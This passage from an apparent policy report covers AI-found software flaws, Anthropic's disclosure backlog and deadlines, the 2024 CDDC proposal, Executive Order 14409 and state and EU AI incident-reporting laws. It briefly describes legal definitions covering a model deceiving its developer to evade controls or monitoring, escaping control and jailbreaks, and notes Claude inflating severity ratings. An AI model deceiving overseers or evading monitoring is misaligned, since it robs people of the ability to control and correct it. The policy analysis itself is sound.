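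Part of the delay is on Anthropic's side. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of those had been reported to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 are duplicates or flaws that maintainers won't fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. In October it wrote that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on the November review.

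Its main response to the bottleneck has been a scanner, launched on 8 October, that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This gets findings to them sooner, but it also moves the checking from Anthropic's paid contractors to people who are often volunteers.

### What a maintainer can absorb

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November the project had published 34 of them. It had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine.

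Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, shows that 94.2% of checked findings were valid. That figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed, and it counts real bugs as valid even if the maintainer chooses not to fix them. Curl is only one project and may be unusual, so it can't establish a general error rate. But Stenberg's experience shows that a batch of reports can create a lot of work for very little improvement in security.

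Claude's severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding which reports to read first, because Claude rates nearly all of them as urgent. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

According to KIberblick, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be filed publicly since 26 October because of an "avalanche" of reports from all senders. Those flaws therefore no longer get the private period that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide.

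KIberblick runs its own small AI scanning project. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, after checking each one and preparing a demonstration, and says that 80% are now fixed. It averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's 7.5, so that number doesn't explain the difference in repair rates. Better checking might, but KIberblick has an interest in this explanation, and its 15 projects may simply have been more responsive. Anthropic could test this by publishing separate repair rates for reports that outside firms had checked and reports they hadn't.

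Organisations fix flaws much faster when they find them in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic itself has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes, although many may have been minor.

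Faster notice therefore helps some recipients far more than others. A bank with a full-time security team could have acted on a warning about the espionage campaign the day it arrived, and each day of delay gave the attackers more time. A volunteer with forty unread reports gains almost nothing from getting another one a week sooner. A checked report with a tested patch, or money to pay someone to review it, would help more. The federal clearinghouse for software flaws set up by the June 2026 executive order will depend on many of the same volunteers.

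### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic is nevertheless about to give maintainers less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the period before the company makes a flaw public from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. The 18 flaws that maintainers patched before hearing from Anthropic are some evidence for this.

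If a maintainer hasn't answered within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. It may allow another 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it aims for seven days in total. IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that serious flaws already past the old limit get 30 more days, after which Anthropic will, starting in January, publish those still unfixed.

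A deadline can make a slow company patch faster, but it doesn't give volunteers more time to work. Suppose a volunteer project can patch ten serious flaws a month and receives forty at once. Under the 90-day limit, it patches thirty in time and Anthropic publishes the other ten while they are still open. Under the 30-day limit, Anthropic publishes thirty open flaws unless it grants extensions.

Anthropic's policy is to avoid this by agreeing on a pace with the maintainer before sending large batches. If it sends ten flaws a month, the project can patch them all in time. But then the last ten stay with Anthropic for three months. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance per month of finding each flaw, the chance of finding a given one of those ten before the project hears about it is 14% (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14). The chance of finding at least one of the ten is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). Slower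 reporting protects the maintainer's time and leaves users exposed for longer. Only more repair capacity reduces both problems. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

### Does early access favour large firms?

The vendor SecurityPal (2026) argued that Glasswing had mostly helped large companies. By late May, Palo Alto Networks had shipped five times its usual number of patches and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster, while open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The order of access also supports this view, since most of the named partners are among the world's largest technology companies and Anthropic announced access for power, water and healthcare organisations eight weeks later. Two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they got early use of a tool some competitors lacked.

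There is still a good case for starting with these companies. Their software runs on most of the world's computers, and a single patch from Microsoft or Apple can protect millions of people. A small clinic gains more from a safer operating system than from access to Mythos, which it has no staff to use. Each additional organisation with access also gives attackers another place from which they could steal the model.

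The support that came with the access is harder to defend. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model, but only $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. Those donations would come to less than $800 for each of the 5,087 reports. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic also helped fund $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the reports. The $4 million and the $12.5 million may overlap.

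*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic added in August. TNW (2026) reported that the grants would pay for patching widely used projects, automating repairs and finding designs that prevent whole classes of attack. But the fund also consists of credits. A maintainer can use them to have Claude draft a patch, and must still find time to check that it works and doesn't break anything else. For most volunteer projects, paying someone to do this checking would probably help more than earlier access to the model.

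## A government clearinghouse, proposed in 2024 and ordered in 2026

Anthropic itself decided which organisations to warn about the espionage campaign and which to admit to Project Glasswing. The United States had no national office to collect findings about what AI models can do and pass them to the people who could respond. In June 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed one, after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They called the process Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities (CDDC). In 2026 President Trump ordered a clearinghouse, but it handles software flaws. Findings about the models themselves fall under a separate, voluntary scheme.

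### How the 2024 proposal would work

CDDC adapts the coordinated disclosure that security researchers use for software. Unlike a software flaw, which usually has one owner who can fix it, a dangerous capability may need a response from several parties at once. If a model can design pathogens, its developer can restrict access, but DNA synthesis companies may also have to improve their screening. CDDC is meant to give all of them as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. That time is useful only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

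The researchers described four gaps in the arrangements that existed in 2024:

| Gap | What was missing | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliable tests, and agreement on which capabilities are dangerous | Money for the US AI Safety Institute to run or oversee tests |
| Reporting | A safe way to tell the government | Legal protection, a standard form and one office to receive reports |
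| Coordination | An office with the authority and staff to pass reports on | A coordinator set up by Congress |
| Defence | An agency responsible for each risk | Lead agencies, each heading a working group |

The reporting gap was partly a legal problem. A tester who checks whether a model can work out nuclear secrets could break the law by receiving them, and confirming that a model can design a controlled drug might mean making the drug. Companies also feared that officials would leak their trade secrets. Their employees had no legal protection if they reported a danger the company wanted to keep secret.

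A finder, who could be on the developer's own test team, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government tester, would report to both the model's developer and the coordinator. The coordinator would identify the kind of risk, decide how urgent the report was, and send it to the working group for that risk. Everyone in the group would get the report at the same time, so agencies would know who else had it. The coordinator would keep any report that didn't fit an existing agency, such as one about a model that can copy itself to other computers. The President and the National Security Council would take over the most severe cases.

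Government agencies could then strengthen the systems at risk, warn allied governments, and order tests of other models trained on a similar scale to find out whether they had the same capability. The developer could pause the model, and cloud companies could refuse to run it.

The researchers did not decide which agency should house the coordinator. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already received some reports on AI models. The US AI Safety Institute would have the expertise and was not part of a regulator, so companies might be more open with it. The cybersecurity agency CISA already ran a system for sharing information about cyber threats with companies, and the Energy Department had classified test facilities and nuclear experts.

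They estimated that the office would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, the staff could spend less than four working days on each. That might be enough to sort reports from the five to ten companies they expected to send most of them. It would be too little if the public sent many poor reports, as happened to the curl project.

In industries such as banking and energy, member companies already warn each other about cyber threats through sharing centres, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is similar. These centres serve their members, who decide what to share. The CDDC coordinator would also accept reports from outsiders and whistleblowers, and send them to agencies with powers that companies lack. The proposal treats this as a minimum, so companies could still share directly with each other.

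### The proposal's cyber scenario

To show how this would work, the researchers imagined a company whose new model is far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The company discovers this in tests midway through training and reports it to the coordinator. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats. CISA checks the test results, finds them alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and plans a more restricted release.

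Over the following year, the agencies responsible for power, water and other sectors use the model, with the company's help, to find and patch flaws in those sectors' systems. Policymakers also require American developers to protect their models better against theft. A year after the first report, a hostile state develops a model with similar abilities and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect.

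The scenario resembles Project Glasswing, with an agency in Anthropic's place, but events since 2024 suggest that its timeline is optimistic. UK AISI put the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, so defenders might not get a year. In the scenario, agencies also patch the major flaws as they find them, but open-source maintainers have fallen far behind on Anthropic's vulnerability reports.

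Nobody in the scenario tells the other AI developers either. If a rival were a few months from finishing a model with the same abilities, it would learn of the danger only from its own tests or from the new security rules. Under the proposal, developers would check whether similar models pose the same danger, but the example does not include this step.

### The reporting duty that disappeared

CDDC relied partly on an existing duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report some test results for their most powerful models to BIS. In case Congress didn't create a stronger duty, the researchers suggested either keeping this one or making reporting fully voluntary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe,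 Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

The duty was fragile even before that, because it rested on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry. The researchers doubted that courts would let the government use it to require complex reporting with no end date. BIS was also poorly placed to share what it received with many other agencies. The researchers therefore wanted Congress to pass a law with deadlines, protection for whistleblowers and assurances that a report would not expose the company to penalties, but Congress has not done so. In mid-2026, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong with a powerful model, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*.

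### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump planned to sign a new order on 21 May 2026 but cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned him that morning and warned that a voluntary review of new models could turn into a licensing system and help China. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text is nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

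The Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2(d) gives the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

- coordinate scans for software flaws, so that several organisations don't scan the same code
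- find flaws and confirm that they are real
- decide which flaws to fix first, and coordinate the repairs and the distribution of patches

AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

Section 3 gives officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them and avoids giving attackers ideas. It also means a company may not know in advance whether its next model will be covered.

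Officials must also design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight by Invitation*, call the reduction the one change that matters.

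The wording leaves developers a lot of control. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access to its model for a single afternoon would comply with the order. As Loring and colleagues point out, the period is tied to the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public, and the order doesn't define a trusted partner. A developer that gives a model to its partners in March and to the public in September could end the government's access in March.

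Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises officials to require a licence or other government approval before a developer releases a model. This limit applies only to what officials do under that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for foreign nationals' access to Fable 5.

### The order compared with the proposal

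| | 2024 proposal | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | What AI models can do | Flaws in software (clearinghouse); what AI models can do (early access) |
| Risks | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, deception, loss of control | Cyber |
| Participation | Mandatory for developers of the most advanced models, voluntary for other finders | Voluntary |
| Coordination | One office for all reports | Treasury for software flaws, the NSA for deciding which models are covered |
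| Legal basis | Preferably a new act of Congress | The President's existing powers |
| What developers get back | Work with agencies on countermeasures and defensive uses | Test results "as appropriate" |
| Owners of smaller models | No promise of notice, though agencies could test similar models | No promise of notice |

The most important difference is in subject. Suppose a new model finds 500 flaws in hospital software. The clearinghouse can collect them, remove duplicates and help get them patched. A report under CDDC would instead describe the model's ability to find such flaws, so power companies and banks would know to expect the same for their own software. The NSA's tests could produce that kind of warning, but the order does not provide for passing their results to the clearinghouse. The NSA takes part in both the tests and the clearinghouse, so it could pass the results on informally.

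The order covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves out much of what CDDC was meant to cover. It gives developers no way to report a finding that their model can help make a pathogen. The researchers' second scenario involves this kind of risk. Someone improves an openly available tool for biological design, and the government follows the tool's progress and gradually develops countermeasures.

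The order directs officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which doesn't limit them to the developer of the model they tested. The NSA could tell OpenAI about a capability it found in an Anthropic model, if secrecy rules and the agreement with Anthropic allowed it. But nothing obliges the NSA to do so, and a developer that hears nothing can't tell whether the NSA found no problem or found one and chose not to share it.

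Owners of smaller models would probably learn the least under either plan. CDDC was to begin with the most advanced models, because new capabilities are most likely to appear in them first. The researchers knew that weaker models might later gain the same capabilities through cheaper training or better tools, and expected the coordinator to expand its coverage over time. Under the order, a smaller developer can ask whether its own model is covered, but has no way to ask whether tests of a stronger model revealed a capability that its model also has.

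The order does more than the proposal for some potential victims. It directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But section 2(e) directs officials to look for existing grant money for tools that detect flaws and does not mention paying anyone to fix them, so it could leave open-source maintainers with a longer backlog of flaws to fix.

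### The clearinghouse opens

In July 2026 the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, within about two weeks of the order's deadline. It is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source software providers are taking part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

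The 2024 researchers did not consider Treasury as a home for the clearinghouse. Frazier and Rozenshtein found the reason for the choice unclear, and suggested that it might reflect Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy since the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Treasury has close ties to banks, which are likely targets, but CISA would be a more obvious contact for a hospital or a small software project.

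The White House said that Gold Eagle had begun receiving flaws and ranking them by priority, but gave no figures for flaws received, patches released or companies taking part. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement didn't explain how companies could join, what rules would govern sharing, or how the clearinghouse would protect details of unpatched flaws. A software company would want those answers before joining, since a leak of those details would greatly help attackers. Consumer Finance Monitor also suggested that banking regulators might eventually mention Gold Eagle in their security guidance, in which case banks might feel less free to stay out.

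Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful, because Claude's own severity ratings are little help with this.

### An unpublished framework for testing models

A White House official said that the government had finished the framework for early access by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order doesn't classify the framework, but the White House decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it only through people who attended briefings on 4 August.

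According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Several officials carry out the review instead of a single office. Limiting employees' access reduces the chance of theft or an accident, but it could slow repairs if the review finds a problem, unless the engineers working on it are exempt.

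Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, but in the 2024 scenario the report arrives partway through training. A review that starts a month before launch gives hospitals and software projects little time to patch vulnerabilities.

Open models are excluded, and companies with less advanced models will probably be left out too. This spares them work, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some companies that release open weights fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Early warning would also be most useful for the excluded open models, because nobody can recall them after release. But many of them are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to send them to the NSA anyway.

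It is unclear how firmly the large companies have committed. Nolan reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. The companies may have accepted the framework in principle without signing anything. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that were not briefed had to decide whether to opt in to terms they hadn't seen.

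### A second reporting system

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It held its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The period ends on about 12 February 2027.

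*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the defence official Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This system is closer to the 2024 proposal than Gold Eagle is, because the reports would concern AI models and their misuse. The task force also commissioned the President's science advisers to write a report on AI risks that will cover biology as well as cybersecurity.

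The new system's legal force is uncertain. The first meeting didn't cover new laws or rules, yet the leaders had warned companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Companies can't tell what they have to report, how soon, or what will happen if they don't. On 3 December, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still described incident reporting as one of the questions the task force was reportedly considering.

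The choice of leaders may also affect what companies report. The 2024 researchers found that fear of penalties discouraged reporting, and the FTC can take companies to court. But the FTC's chairman is well placed to tell developers what they may share with each other under antitrust law. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, observed that CISA, which led the response in the 2024 scenario, has no visible part in the task force. If CISA's staff don't see the jailbreak reports, someone else will have to warn the operators of power grids and hospitals.

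### The case for a voluntary scheme

A voluntary scheme can start quickly. Gold Eagle opened within weeks, whereas Congress has yet to pass the law that CDDC proposed in 2024. The President also had limited power to go further. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would have blocked a mandatory licensing scheme that Congress had not authorised. A duty to report is a smaller burden than a licence. Biden's order imposed such a duty, but on a legal basis that the CDDC researchers thought shaky.

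The largest developers have also sometimes cooperated without being required to. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments on testing from leading companies. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) treats these commitments as a point of continuity between the two administrations. CAISI's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were voluntary too.

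A compulsory review would slow developers down in a competitive market and could overwhelm the reviewers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cited an observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would be reviewing about six models at once if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30. They thought even the longer review was justified despite these drawbacks. They saw the real alternative as government access arranged privately, on terms that vary from case to case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball had called "opaque and essentially lawless".

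The Frontier Model Forum warned that broad reporting duties bury serious reports. That warning applies here too, because many of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

### What a voluntary scheme leaves to personal contacts

Loring and colleagues objected that the order lets companies decide how much the government sees. Developers are the first to see their models' most dangerous abilities, and those most likely to volunteer are the ones that already test carefully. The government may therefore learn least about the models it most needs to examine. The framework also gives it no power to refuse a release, and in Loring and colleagues' view, without that power the government is only observing developers, not overseeing them.

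A coordinator also learns less from silence when reporting is voluntary. Let p be the share of new models that have a certain dangerous capability, and r the share of those that developers report. If nobody reports a capability that isn't there, the chance that an unreported model has it is

$$P = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that p is 20%. If a law gets developers to report 90% of the dangerous models, the chance that an unreported model is dangerous is about 2%. If they voluntarily report only 30%, it is about 15%, not much below the 20% the coordinator would assume without any reports. But a duty to report what they find may also lead developers to look less hard. If they found only half of the dangerous models and reported 90% of those, the chance would be about 12%, and the law would lose most of its advantage. A reporting duty therefore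 works best together with a duty to test.

The order's history shows how much depends on who can reach the President. A telephone call stopped a modest draft hours before the ceremony, and the final version placed lighter demands on the companies. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that stable policy would have to come from Congress. The framework's details have the same weakness, because officials and a few developers decide in private what counts as state of the art and who is a trusted partner. Just Security warned that the order could let officials and leading companies restrict a model to a favoured group indefinitely. It cited a law firm's advice that companies approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who wants lighter ones, both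 objected to the secrecy.

A mandatory scheme would not automatically solve this. OpenAI plans to press for mandatory evaluations, which Just Security argues could further entrench the largest companies. Much depends on whether the rules are public and who applies them. Trahan is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership. She argued that people could then see and question that oversight.

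Some of the companies that would have to comply now also favour compulsion. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. These tests would give officials the same information about every leading developer's model, including those whose owners would never have volunteered. But officials would not learn from them about a jailbreak discovered after release, and the owner of a weaker model would not learn that it has the same fault. Those findings need a separate reporting duty, which only some states have created so far.

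## Reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California, New York and Illinois each require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the term mostly covers events in which people have already suffered serious harm. It usually excludes jailbreaks and alarming test results. The European Union also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. It receives test results as well, because developers that follow its code of practice send officials a report on each new model around its release.

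### The same definition in three states

California acted first. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving its own models. There are four kinds:

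- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

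The second kind matters most for misuse. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

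The definition therefore covers a model that only helps a person with a weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts more or less alone. If criminals directed a model through an attack on hospitals that did $2 billion of damage, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report. A court would have to decide how much direction from a criminal counts as meaningful oversight.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or website. Availability from another company's model doesn't count, so that company's weak safeguards can't reduce anyone else's duty to report. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June by pointing out that other companies' models gave the same help, but that argument would not work here.

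New York and Illinois adopted the same definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* dates the signing of the Illinois law, SB 315, to 6 July.

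### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
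| Duty to report incidents starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| First public summary by officials | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | None specified |

The 24-hour notice goes to the police or another suitable public safety authority. The danger must come from a critical safety incident, so the notice requirement shortens the deadline without adding new kinds of reportable incidents.

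The states' reporting periods also begin at different points. In New York and Illinois, the period begins, at the latest, when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery. If a developer has good reason to believe on 1 March that an incident has occurred and confirms it on 10 March, its report is due in New York and Illinois by 4 March, but perhaps not in California until 25 March. The New York law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so from January the leading companies will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline.

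A state report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the prompts or explain which safeguard failed, so another developer could not use it to look for the same fault.

Other developers are unlikely to see reports filed under the state laws. California and Illinois officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. None of these lists includes rival developers or the likely targets of an attack. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. The public gets an annual summary with anonymised totals, which leaves out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

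Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, with each new model, though they may redact it to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries, normally every three months, about catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but only these large developers can be fined for failing to report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York and Illinois it rises to $3 million after the first violation.

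Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks the developer's safety framework and published reports. Incident reporting is covered in a separate section of the act, so an auditor would examine it only as far as the framework describes how the company identifies and handles incidents. Officials and the public get a redacted copy of the audit.

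Federal rules could replace some of these reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must designate as substitutes any federal requirements that are at least equivalent to its own, including on audits. California and New York may do the same for incident reporting, though New York would still want copies of the reports. The unpublished federal framework for testing models before release is unlikely to qualify, because what is known about it concerns early access, not incidents.

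### What the EU gets before and after a release

The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models in capability and have effects large enough to spread across the EU market. Developers can show that they follow these rules by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, and those that don't sign must comply with the Act in another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list.

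*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets different reporting deadlines for different harms. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely.

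These triggers are much broader than those in the US states. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, but probably not as a critical safety incident in California, because no deaths or billion-dollar losses are known and people chose the targets. Anthropic took ten days to work out the campaign's extent. The Code requires a first report within five days, but the developer can mark what it doesn't yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks. By the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, it should also have explained the cause, including the prompts used and the safeguards that failed.

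The Code's other main reporting requirement applies even without an incident. By the time a developer puts a model on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies doing so. The report includes all test results relevant to the model's systemic risks, an account of how the developer ran the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office agrees, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides a shorter version at once.

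The AI Office gets this report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. The US government's new cyber tests are classified, so an American developer might have to leave the test results out of its report.

Samwald and colleagues also consider at least 20 business days suitable for most tests, from design to analysis, and expect developers to give outside evaluators adequate time too. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, although its test network already existed.

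The developer must update the Model Report if something later undermines its reasons for releasing the model, as a serious jailbreak might. The developer itself decides whether a jailbreak is serious enough. Anthropic considered Amazon's bypass minor, so under this rule it could have concluded that no update was necessary. When an update is required, the developer only has to finish it within a "reasonable amount of time", and then has five business days to send it.

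### Relying on another company's model

If a developer's new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release, offer them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its Model Report. It must still send the full report to the AI Office and justify the comparison in it.

The reference model has to meet three conditions:

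1. Its developer put it on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The company relying on it has "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

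The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, and the company must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The second condition gives a model's owner control over who can use the model as a reference. The Code presumes that a developer has visibility into another company's model only if the developer has everything it needs for a full risk assessment, "including the model parameters" (the weights). Because this is only a presumption, a developer without the weights could still try to show that it knows enough. But it would have to allow a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know, which makes it harder to show that its own model is no more dangerous. For a closed model, the owner's cooperation is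 therefore close to a legal condition for using the exemption.

The comparison also has a different purpose from the one in the voluntary US guidelines, where the proxy is often weaker than the new model. The EU rule requires the new model to be no stronger than the reference, so it best suits a company releasing a smaller version of its own model. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of Anthropic demonstrating that Opus, its largest model, is safe and applying similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet. A small company whose model is weaker than a leading competitor's could also save a lot of work this way, but the competitor is unlikely to share its weights.

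Open-weight models seem to offer a way around this, since anyone can download the weights, but they must still meet the other conditions. DeepSeek released R1-0528 before the Code was published, so the model may meet the first of these. But its poor results in CAISI's jailbreak test give good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. A newer DeepSeek model could be a reference only if the AI Office had received a Model Report for it.

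The rule gives the reference model's owner no duties towards the companies that rely on it. Suppose a small company gets full access to a competitor's model under a contract and uses it as a reference. In March the competitor discovers that its model can help someone make a pathogen, so the model loses its status as a safe reference. The wording suggests that the small company's six months to replace it start then, even if the small company doesn't hear about the discovery until August. The small company could protect itself by including a duty to notify in the access contract.

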